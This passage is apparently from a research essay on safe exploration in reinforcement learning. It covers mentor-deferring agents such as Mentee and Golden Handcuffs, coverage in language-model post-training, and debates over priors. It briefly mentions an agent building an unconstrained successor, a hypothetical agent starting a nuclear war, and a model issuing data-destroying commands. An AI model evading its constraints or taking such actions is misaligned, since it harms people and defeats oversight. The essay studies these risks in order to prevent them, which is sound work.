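Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee considers all computable environments, whereas Kosoy's agent considers a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states. When Mentee isn't deferring to the mentor, it maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs.

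Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by handing over control for *m* steps, for each value of *m*. The more it expects to learn per step, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. One-step handovers contribute at most 1/2 to the probability of deferring, two-step handovers at most 1/6, and three-step handovers at most 1/12. The calculation also includes estimates from recent steps, so that a promising handover has a chance to run its full length.

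How often Mentee defers therefore depends on its prior, and the more firmly it holds a false belief, the less often it asks for the help that would correct it. Suppose Mentee is in Armstrong's Heaven and knows that its mentor outputs a 1 with probability one half. If its prior odds are 101 to 1 that it is in Hell, it expects to learn about 0.04 bits from letting the mentor act for one step. If the odds are a million to one, it expects to learn about 0.00001 bits, and it is about 3,700 times less likely to hand over control for one step.

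Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee still defers to its mentor often enough that, with probability 1, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, even as its probability of deferring tends to zero. The proof requires that the agent's priors give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the agent's effective horizon stay bounded. The theorems don't establish how long this takes.

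In the grid of traps and reward dispensers, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on 6.7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. Mentee lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only while exploring. While pursuing reward, it can still destroy itself if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. Its initial beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so it can't infer that an action is dangerous because the mentor avoids it. With the prior in Dai's example, Mentee could try to blow up the sun even after watching its mentor leave it alone for a million steps. Kosoy's agent would delegate to its mentor first, as long as its list of hypotheses still included one in which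 the mentor never destroys the sun.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut and colleagues state that their agent begins with no prior knowledge. It assigns no probabilities to different environments and never observes its reward. It records the situations in which it asked for help and what the mentor did.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks through its records for the situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations differ by more than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor what to do and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also occasionally asks the mentor at random, which gives the learning algorithm its training data.

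Suppose the agent advises on spots in X-rays and describes each spot only by its size. It has recorded that the mentor chose to wait for a 3 mm spot and to operate for a 9 mm spot. The agent follows the algorithm's proposal only if the mentor chose the same action for a spot within 0.5 mm of the new one's size. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. If the next spot measures 3.3 mm and the algorithm proposes waiting, the agent waits. If the algorithm proposes operating, the agent asks, because the only recorded operation was for a spot 5.7 mm larger. It also asks before waiting with a 4 mm spot, because the only recorded decision to wait was for a spot 1 mm smaller.

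The method works only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe can differ by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations from what it would be if the mentor chose the action in the current one. With *L* = 0.02 per mm, copying from a situation 0.5 mm away adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure distances between situations. It also needs a known class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

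Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret against the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, *T*, even when some errors are irreversible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both bounds grow as

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, this comes to 3 per cent of the first million steps. With two features it is 10 per cent, with ten it is 53 per cent, and with a hundred it is 93 per cent. An agent with ten features would need 10²² steps to get the share down to 10 per cent. Plaut and colleagues themselves describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when *n* is large, and suggest that data collected in advance could improve them considerably.

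The claim to have no prior knowledge is fair in the sense that the agent has no prior weights. But the measure of distance supplies much of the knowledge that a prior would otherwise supply. Plaut and colleagues point out that the risk might jump for any spot over 3 mm. A good description would then place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, which requires somebody to know about the jump. Two patients may also match on every recorded feature even though only one of them has the enzyme DPD. Plaut and colleagues compare the need for exact distances to the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

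### An agent with little to gain and much to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to universal priors and has the agent defer to a mentor on a schedule that doesn't depend on those priors. The design starts with AIXI and widens the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number.

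Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step and finds a new scheme that would probably earn 1. The agent assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that the scheme leads to the worst possible reward forever. If that reward is 0, the scheme's expected reward is 0.999 per step, and the agent adopts it. If the worst reward is −1,000, the expected reward falls to −0.001, and the agent keeps its current 0.9 rather than risk losing it.

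A mentor takes control in two circumstances:

- At step *t*, with probability *t*^(−1/3), the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout.
- Whenever the best policy the agent can find has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts for one step. This is the safety trigger.

At all other times, the agent maximizes expected reward.

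The schedule for rollouts depends only on the time and the discount factor, so it is the same for every prior. To find the largest share of time that rollouts can take, add up the chance of a rollout at each step times its length. The chances sum to at most 1.5*T*^(2/3) over *T* steps, and no rollout is longer than ln *T*/(6(1 − γ)). Multiplying these and dividing by *T* gives

ln *T* / (4(1 − γ)*T*^(1/3)).

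The table shows the result for γ = 0.99.

| Steps so far | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Largest share of time in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1% | 230 steps | no useful limit |
| 10⁹ | 0.1% | 345 steps | 52% |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 steps | 7% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.001% | 576 steps | 0.9% |

The formula gives 345 per cent at a million steps and first drops below 100 per cent at around 100 million. The mentor is in fact in control for much of the early period. Around the millionth step, a rollout starts after an average wait of about 100 steps and lasts 230, so the mentor is in control roughly 70 per cent of the time.

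### What the prior still determines

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. More exactly, they take the agent's shortfall against that mentor at each step, square it, and limit the expected sum over *T* steps. With a single mentor, one of the largest terms in the limit is

4(*L* + 2)² *T*^(2/3) ln(1/*w*),

where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. The sum grows more slowly than *T*, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero for any *w* above zero.

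The logarithm matters greatly when an agent has a dogmatic prior. With a threshold of 0.01, that prior leaves each environment with at least 1/200 of its ordinary weight, which raises ln(1/*w*) by at most 5.3. AIXI with this prior keeps the robot on its charger forever, but the Golden Handcuffs agent soon enters a rollout. If the mentor then drives the robot off the charger and earns some reward, this disproves the threat. In that case, a bad choice of programming language only delays learning, much as it does for a predictor.

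The delay can be very long, though. With one mentor, γ = 0.99, *L* = 100 and a prior weight of one in a thousand, the full bound guarantees nothing until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps, which is over a million years at a thousand steps per second. With a prior weight of one in a million, the delay is about six times as long. A real agent might learn much faster than the worst-case bound implies, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments.

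The prior also affects how often the safety trigger fires. Since real rewards are never negative, the agent becomes increasingly confident that rewards in the near future won't be negative either, and the expected number of times the trigger fires over its whole life is at most

(*L*/(1 − γ)) ln(1/*w*).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 69,000 steps. So how much the agent defers in total depends on its prior, although the schedule of random rollouts does not.

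### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety theorem covers any event *E* that a program can recognize from the history up to the agent's latest action, such as "the agent has just opened valve 7". Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If *L* is at least 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*), where *C* is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes *E* before one of its mentors has.

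The proof uses hypotheses that every universal prior contains. For any simple event that hasn't happened yet, some of these hypotheses match the agent's other predictions until the event occurs, then predict a reward of −*L* forever. The extra code this requires is short if the event is easy to recognize, so these hypotheses have appreciable weight. Experience before the event can't reduce that weight much, because they predict it as well as the agent's other hypotheses do.

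Suppose they have a combined probability of one in a thousand, and *L* is 1,999. Opening the valve is then worth at most

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,999 = −1.

The agent is in control only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it won't choose to open the valve. If every available action would open the valve, the safety trigger fires and a mentor chooses the action.

A dogmatic prior controls AIXI with a similar threat, but the Golden Handcuffs agent needs no special prior, because a large *L* makes even improbable punishments matter. The same is true in Dai's example. If *L* is large enough for that event, even an agent that is 60 per cent sure that good things will follow if the sun blows up will not blow it up unless a mentor does so first.

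Making *L* that large may be impractical. If a program needs 1,000 bits to recognize the destruction of the sun from camera images, *L* must exceed 10³⁰⁰. Each further bit doubles the required *L*, which roughly quadruples the main terms in the bound on the agent's shortfall. The time before that bound guarantees anything then grows about 64-fold. The designer also can't calculate *K*(*E*) in general, so they can't be sure a given *L* is large enough.

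The protection also wears off as mentors cause the event themselves. If *L* is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent might cause the event after it has happened 36 times. This is useful for routine actions, because otherwise the agent could never take over anything new from its mentors.

The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. If no mentor can achieve something and a short program can recognize it, a large *L* prevents the agent from achieving it too. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if someone can show that they are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable.

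### How far this meets the two requirements

The *t*^(−1/3) schedule is very close to the floor Armstrong wanted, since a designer can write it down without looking at the prior. Random actions on this schedule would eventually lead the agent into any trap that stayed within reach, but here a mentor does the exploring. If the mentor knows how to avoid traps, exploring carries no risk, so the schedule meets requirement (b), which limits the danger that forced exploration adds.

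Mentoring meets requirement (a) only in part. Rollouts correct the agent's false beliefs about what happens when it behaves like one of its mentors. If no mentor drives the robot off its charger, the agent may never learn what lies beyond the charger, however much reward is there. The agent is guaranteed to do as well as the best mentor rather than as well as possible, and this weaker guarantee allows it to leave possible traps untested.

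Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this much deferral is enough. They don't prove that a schedule that falls faster would fail, so theirs also isn't a proven minimum like Lai and Robbins's bound.

### Mentors who are wrong

A mentor who is almost always safe may not be safe enough. The schedule allows up to about 150 million rollouts in the first 10¹² steps, so if the mentor makes a fatal error in one rollout in a million, the agent can expect such an error long before those steps are over. But a mentor working alone would also make errors, and would be in control for all 10¹² steps. Deferring to this mentor may therefore be safer than letting the mentor do the entire job, even though the mentor doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

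An overcautious mentor causes a different problem. If the mentor wrongly believes that all mushrooms are deadly, Mentee never sees anyone eat one. Kosoy's agent may even conclude from the mentor's behaviour that mushrooms are a trap. Kosoy's definition of sanity rules out such a mentor wherever eating mushrooms is the only optimal action, but the designer could not notice the problem without knowing that eating them is optimal.

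Adding mentors helps with caution but makes recklessness worse. The Golden Handcuffs agent competes with its best mentor, but its safety theorem covers only events that no mentor causes, so a single reckless mentor is enough to remove the protection. With ten equally likely mentors, the main term containing ln(1/*w*) is also 100 times as large as with one.

The agents also tend to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which may be just as unfamiliar to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say that the right mentor depends on the task: an agent that flies needs a pilot, and one that performs surgery needs a surgeon. They also note that a person who could recognize every dangerous action in time would do better to veto those actions and otherwise leave the agent alone. In a complex environment, however, a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar,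 without being able to recognize the danger. When the agent defers instead, the mentor only has to know something safe to do next.

A mentor may not be able to stay safe if the agent has already created a situation the mentor would never have got into. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they have to deal with the results of other policies' actions. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for "corrupt states", in which the agent can no longer learn anything relevant from the mentor's choices, but the agent has to avoid those states while the mentor is still reliable.

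For some decisions, nobody knows which actions are safe. In Dai's example of an experiment that may destroy the universe, an agent could defer to a physicist, but a worried physicist would refuse to run it and a confident one would go ahead. Neither has evidence that the agent lacks, so when the designer chooses a mentor, they are choosing which physicist's prior the agent will act on.

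## How does pretraining change how much a language model must explore?

Before any reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns from what people have written about what they know and do. In this stage, called pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The result is called the base model. During reinforcement learning, the base model writes answers to problems, a program or a person scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

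The model usually explores without any special rule, because it picks each token at random according to its learned probabilities and so occasionally writes an unlikely answer. These probabilities act much like a prior, because they determine which answers the model tries at all.

### Coverage

If the base model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.001, it needs 1,000 samples on average to produce one correct answer. The chance that *n* samples all miss is 0.999ⁿ, so about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. If the probability is one in a million, the same chance of success takes about 3 million samples.

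Without pretraining, a language model would have almost no chance of finding a particular answer by exploring. A program that picked 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a given 20-token answer about once in 10⁹⁴ tries.

Coverage is the formal version of this idea. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient by comparing the base model with a target policy π*, which earns as much reward as possible after a penalty for straying from the base model. The coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts *x* and answers *y*, of

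π*(*y* | *x*) / π_base(*y* | *x*).

If the target gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 and the base model gives it with probability 0.001, the coefficient is 0.9/0.001, or 900. Finding the answer by chance takes roughly that many samples from the base model, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

Foster and colleagues count the answers an algorithm draws separately from the answers it has scored. They prove that in the worst case an algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible answers scored or draw a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to limits set by the penalty and the size of the model. In their proof, there is a single hidden good answer, which the algorithm can find either by searching blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially long, or by sampling until the answer turns up.

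The number of scored answers can stay small even when coverage is poor. The SpannerSampling algorithm begins by drawing many pairs of answers, and it gets scores for a pair only when the two answers differ in some way that earlier scores don't cover. Poor coverage then increases the amount of computation needed more than the amount of feedback.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by a share of answers rather than by the worst case. Its coverage profile is the probability that an answer drawn from a reference distribution is at least *N* times as likely under that distribution as under the model. If the reference always answers correctly and the profile is 5 per cent at *N* = 1,000, picking the best of roughly 1,000 samples will fail about 5 per cent of the time. In a graph-reasoning task, further training could make coverage worse even while the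 model's average predictions kept improving, so a model that predicts better can be a worse starting point for exploration.

Poor coverage also increases the amount of feedback that the simplest learning methods need. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a simplified language model that learns only from whether its whole answer is right. The number of scored answers it needs grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of answering correctly. This formula includes the base model's probability, whereas the minimum for bandits contained no prior weights. If the base model does little better than random guessing, the number of scored answers needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

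Scoring each step keeps the number of attempts needed from growing exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose someone is guessing a 12-digit code. If she learns only whether the whole code is right, she faces 10¹² possibilities. If she learns whether each digit is right as she guesses it, she needs at most 120 guesses. But somebody has to know which steps are good, so this feedback adds knowledge that the base model lacks.

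### Can training get beyond the base model?

In principle, a language model assigns every possible answer a nonzero probability, just as a universal prior gives some weight to every computable environment. The practical question is whether reinforcement learning finds answers that the base model would almost never produce.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning doesn't expand a language model's reasoning capacity. The paper measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one sample, but their base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain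 this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Training had made the models more reliable on familiar kinds of answer but had narrowed the range they tried.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found the opposite in an artificial task. A model has to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying known rules, and on harder problems the ordinary solution is too long for the space allowed. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest sets, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step where the rules take two.

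The model found these shortcuts by building on its success with easy problems. Three fifths of its training problems had solutions that fitted in the space allowed, and the base model could solve half of the comparable test problems within 64 attempts.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation alone almost perfectly. Qu tested the models on sequences of two to four operations that included both. Some versions of the models had also seen 100 worked examples of such sequences.

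| Model | No examples: before training | After | 100 examples: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |

The figures give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gemma improved from zero, which seems to contradict the pattern, but Qu checked the 2,000 problems used for its training and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts each. Those rare successes were enough for Gemma to improve, while models that knew every component but never combined them did not.

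More detailed rewards can make up for poor coverage. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2 per cent, while giving partial credit for five steps of the known solution raised it to 92.2 per cent. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it didn't solve the problem with either reward, though partial credit restored some of the steps.

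The starting probability is only part of the explanation. In another test, a different model began with a 3.5 per cent chance of producing a certain film quotation, and reinforcement learning with no partial credit raised that to 99.9 per cent.

### Language models as bandit players

A trained model can also explore within a conversation, without further training, by choosing options and reading the results. Work from 2024 had raised doubts about how well language models do this. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three more recent models on three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each option once is enough to identify the best.

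The experiment varied only the names of the options. Some names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", and others were ranks, either accurate or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret in a version of the task about recommending clothes. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1 is a standard bandit algorithm that uses only the rewards.

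| Player | Random names | Honest ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen explored about as well as UCB1. With accurate ranks, it did better than any method that has to explore, because it could go straight to the best option. With swapped ranks, OLMo chose the worst option every time. Gemini was much less sensitive to ranks, but its regret on the same clothing task rose to 0.56 with misleading names about which clothes would suit the user.

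Austin and colleagues also changed the prompt. Warning the models that names might mislead them increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it greatly. These changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, though the effect varied widely in size. The instruction thus works like a minimum exploration rate, and a developer who doesn't know whether the names are trustworthy can't tell whether it will help.

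The models also explored more when the payments were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from text what scale of reward to expect, so they treat a negative number as a poor result.

They ran each condition only ten times and chose small or inexpensive models. The strongest models of late 2026 may explore much better. Training can also help. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning made language models less greedy on bandit tasks.

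### Where the comparison with a prior fails

A Bayesian agent has beliefs about environments and a separate rule for acting on them, whereas a language model has only next-token probabilities, with no list of environments and their weights that a designer could inspect. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a small world in which they could measure this difference.

In their game, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five. In 5 per cent of chests, the rule has changed and only a hammer works. After one failure with the key, the correct probability that the rule has changed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21 per cent. After two failures it is 57 per cent. If one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44 per cent. The Bayes-optimal player therefore tries the key again after one failure and always switches to the hammer after two.

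The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games by a player who switched with exactly the probability that the rule had changed, as Thompson sampling would if it drew a new world at every step. The base models learned to switch 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Reinforcement learning changed these rates to 10 and 77 per cent. The base models' choices therefore matched the correct beliefs but weren't Bayes-optimal. Reinforcement learning brought the choices closer to optimal, but the correct beliefs could no longer be inferred from them.

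In other versions, most of the recorded games came from a player who stuck with the key until it had failed four times. The chests hadn't changed, so the correct belief after two failures was still 57 per cent. But the base models copied the players' habits and rarely switched. When the games showed a switch after two failures in at most one decision in 232, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training reduced the small remaining probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning reward.

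More practice could reverse this. The learning algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful switch. With four to eight times as much training as before, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level.

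The number 35 is specific to their game and training method, but it shows why counting the attempts needed for a first success can understate how much a model must explore. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts, and 35 successful groups take about 35,000. A Bayesian agent could learn as much from a single decisive result.

A Bayesian agent that knew its rewards were random would learn nothing from them, but random rewards can still change a language model's behaviour. When Clay and colleagues trained one model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy on a separate test of school mathematics fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. A model from another family improved after similar training. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards reinforce whatever a model already tends to write, so the result depends on whether those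 habits were good.

### Fewer attempts are not always safer attempts

In all these experiments, the model loses at most some reward for a wrong answer and can try again, so none of them contains a trap. The experiments help a developer estimate how many attempts a model will need, but coverage measures only how often good answers appear, not how often ruinous ones do.

Suppose a model managing a server has a 0.001 chance per attempt of writing the command that fixes a fault, and a 0.0001 chance of writing one that destroys the data. If every command runs on the real server, the risk of losing the data is 26 per cent over 3,000 attempts and 97 per cent over 35,000. Better pretraining could raise the chance of writing the right command to 0.01. The model would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within about 300 attempts, with a 3 per cent risk of losing the data, provided the pretraining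 hadn't also made the destructive command more likely.

The developer could run the commands on a disposable copy of the server, but the copy would have to fail in the same ways as the original. The developer could also let the model draft thousands of commands and run only a few, but that requires a way to recognize a destructive command before running it. Explicit safe-exploration methods also need this kind of knowledge. The model's own probabilities are a poor substitute, since a command that is routine in most of its training text may be destructive on one unusual machine.

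Generalization can also make a model likely to take actions it never tried in training. The chest game had nine rules with different obstacles and tools, and in nearly every training run the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. The tool happened to be a good choice, but if it had been a trap, training would have made a model that was unlikely to use it almost certain to do so.

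## Where could a good prior come from?

A language model gets its starting probabilities from pretraining, but someone who designs an agent with an explicit prior has to choose that prior. The people who discussed Leike and Hutter's result in 2015 disagreed about whether there is a right choice.

### Is there a correct prior?

Dai hoped so, but the commenter who wanted a pure learning phase did not think so. Dai then suggested the weaker idea that there might still be "the right prior for me", which designers could somehow extract from a person and build into an AI.

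The commenter liked this better but pointed out a difficulty. An agent multiplies each world's weight by the value of what would happen there and adds up the results, so an observer can infer only the products from its choices. Armstrong's agent outputs 0 forever because it thinks Hell is 101 times as likely as Heaven. Suppose a second agent thinks the two are equally likely but cares 101 times as much about reward in Hell. Ignoring the shared factor of one half, always outputting 0 is worth 0.01 + 101 × 0.01 = 1.02 to this agent and outputting 1 is worth 1, so it also outputs 0 forever. An observer must therefore assume something about a person's values before inferring their prior from their behaviour.

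Another commenter argued that a prior is good to the extent that it gives a high probability to the universe we actually live in, and that no prior is right in itself. Testing priors against data would require a prior over priors, so the commenter thought designers should pick something reasonable, such as all LISP programs, with more weight on simpler ones. Even a crazy hypothesis would then have some weight, and if it were true, a little evidence would make it the most probable. Armstrong likewise guessed that an ordinary language like C++ would work, though he had no proof.

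But an agent may be able to get that little evidence only by taking the action it fears. A simplicity prior also excludes some worlds. *Probabilities are not the right concept* describes an old example of Dai's, in which aliens who have proved trustworthy in every other way say they have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general, so a prior over computable worlds gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, and no demonstration could raise it.

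### What the weights might mean

Dai had already asked what a prior is supposed to represent. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four readings of the weights that people give to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
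- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai objects to all four mainly because the weights seem arbitrary. A prior should describe the beliefs of someone who has not yet observed anything, but nobody can write one down without putting information into it. For example, anyone who inspects a universal prior can work out which programming language its author chose. Evolution has presumably built some useful expectations into people's genes. But if evolution approximates Bayesian updating, it also started from a prior, and that prior could not have come from earlier learning.

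Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. In 2015, Dai was still mostly torn between the third and the fourth. If the fourth is right, Armstrong's agent cares mostly about what happens in Hell and has made no mistake about the facts, so a designer who dislikes its behaviour disagrees with its values.

One reader asked why anyone would bother with unpleasant worlds when they could choose to care only about worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai replied that people don't actually have that prior. If a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real wouldn't lead the reader to put all their money into lottery tickets, Dai argued, then the reader presumably already cares more about simple worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point. In 2022, *What does "probability" really mean?* reported an impression that many people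 on LessWrong preferred the fourth reading, but expressed reservations about that reading.

Dai's reply suggests that people have something like a simplicity prior, but it doesn't specify that prior precisely enough to decide whether to run a dangerous experiment. The worried physicist and the confident one could both refuse to spend all their money on lottery tickets and still disagree about the experiment.

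### Does rationality include optimism?

In 2018 Kosoy published a research agenda on the mathematical theory of learning agents, and its treatment of traps led to a long debate with a critic in the comments. Kosoy wanted a definition of intelligence that explains why intelligence works. Traps make it impossible for an agent to do well in every computable environment, so the definition has to assume something about the environment.

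Kosoy thought the assumption should be a kind of optimism. Kosoy called the failure that keeps Armstrong's agent outputting 0 in Heaven "Bayesian paranoia", and gave the example of an agent that never lifts its left arm for fear of being sent to hell. Kosoy suspected our intuitive idea of rationality excludes this, and added that optimism has a good track record. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

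The track record is weaker evidence than it seems. If one of those experiments had destroyed the world, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who can check the record will find no such disaster, however great the danger was. Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to report them. Early chemists did poison themselves and blow things up, and the damage stayed local.

The critic thought that people avoid traps mainly by thinking. Nobody is born with the scientific knowledge needed to deal with CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody could discover it all in one lifetime. Kosoy answered that people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was apparent, so the case is a poor guide to dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

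The critic would give up on asymptotic optimality and build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee across a broad class of environments. That agent would still need a good prior, and the critic agreed that specifying the right one directly seems hard.

Kosoy objected that such an agent is only good on average over its prior, so its success in our world would look like a coincidence. Human intelligence evolved in a fairly restricted environment, yet it worked in very different ones. The critic saw no coincidence, because evolution is a process of trial and error that selects priors that work. But the critic came to accept part of Kosoy's point, agreeing that the existence of a *simple* prior that does well in our universe needs an explanation and that Bayesian theory doesn't provide one.

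### Learnable priors

Kosoy calls a class of environments learnable if some method's regret, as a share of the available reward, goes to zero in every environment in the class as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The method may depend on γ.

The class with two unlabelled buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, isn't learnable. It becomes learnable if the agent can spend one step reading a manual that correctly identifies the buttons. The same traps are still there, but the agent now has a safe way to find out where they are. An agent that reads the manual first loses one step of reward in either world, which is 1 per cent of the total if γ is 0.99 and 0.01 per cent if γ is 0.9999.

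Learnability is a property of a whole class of environments. Any class with only one environment is learnable, however many traps that environment contains, because the learning method can be the best policy for it. A designer can therefore ask whether a given list of candidate universes is learnable, but not whether our universe is. Kosoy notes that checking whether a list is learnable is computationally intractable in general.

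Kosoy asked the critic which of the two button worlds a sensible prior should exclude. The critic wouldn't exclude either, and would have the agent maximize expected utility instead.

Kosoy also noticed that what counts as a trap depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is safe. The two environments then become one, and no policy can do better in it than pressing a button at random. The agent has no regret, so by definition the environment contains no trap, even though half of the agents that press a button still end up in hell.

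### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy speculated that people survive exploring because reality has layers, and whoever has studied the earlier layers can explore the next one safely. In the formal version, a series of learning algorithms run one after another, each more powerful than the last. Suppose the first falls into a trap once in a million steps on average and runs for 1,000 steps, so its total risk is about 0.1 per cent. The second then starts with everything the first observed, and is assumed to fall into traps at a low rate too. Kosoy's real-world example of such a series is evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and perhaps then an artificial general intelligence.

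As evidence, Kosoy pointed out that in billions of years evolution has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth. The critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome where 99 per cent of humans die would be unacceptable even if the rest might rebuild.

The critic also doubted that people could fully explore their current layer, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that this was the opposite of the idea, because people have already learned enough from earlier layers to know that nuclear war is bad without trying it.

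But they don't know it for certain. The critic imagined an agent that assigns a 5 per cent probability to nuclear war being beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. If this agent used Thompson sampling, it would start a war on 5 per cent of its draws. If its beliefs didn't change, it would have a 64 per cent chance of starting one within 20 draws.

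Kosoy suggested that a suitable agent would first discard the hypothesis that war is good, because its initial policy of keeping the peace loses value much faster if that hypothesis is true. This would prevent the war, but the agent would reject the hypothesis because it makes learning difficult, without any evidence against it.

Kosoy conceded that the layers assumption can also be trivial. For any learnable class, a designer can name the successful learning algorithm itself as the first layer, and the assumption then holds automatically. It becomes interesting only with some restriction on the first layer, such as a limit on its computation.

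Kosoy later made the layers more concrete in a proposal called the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent picks actions at random from those on every list, learns what they do and drops the hypotheses that predicted wrongly. More actions may then be on all the remaining lists, and the agent repeats the process. In the example with the manual, reading it is on both lists. Reading it eliminates one hypothesis, and the agent can then press the button that is safe under the other. Without the manual, no action is on both lists and the agent can't start.

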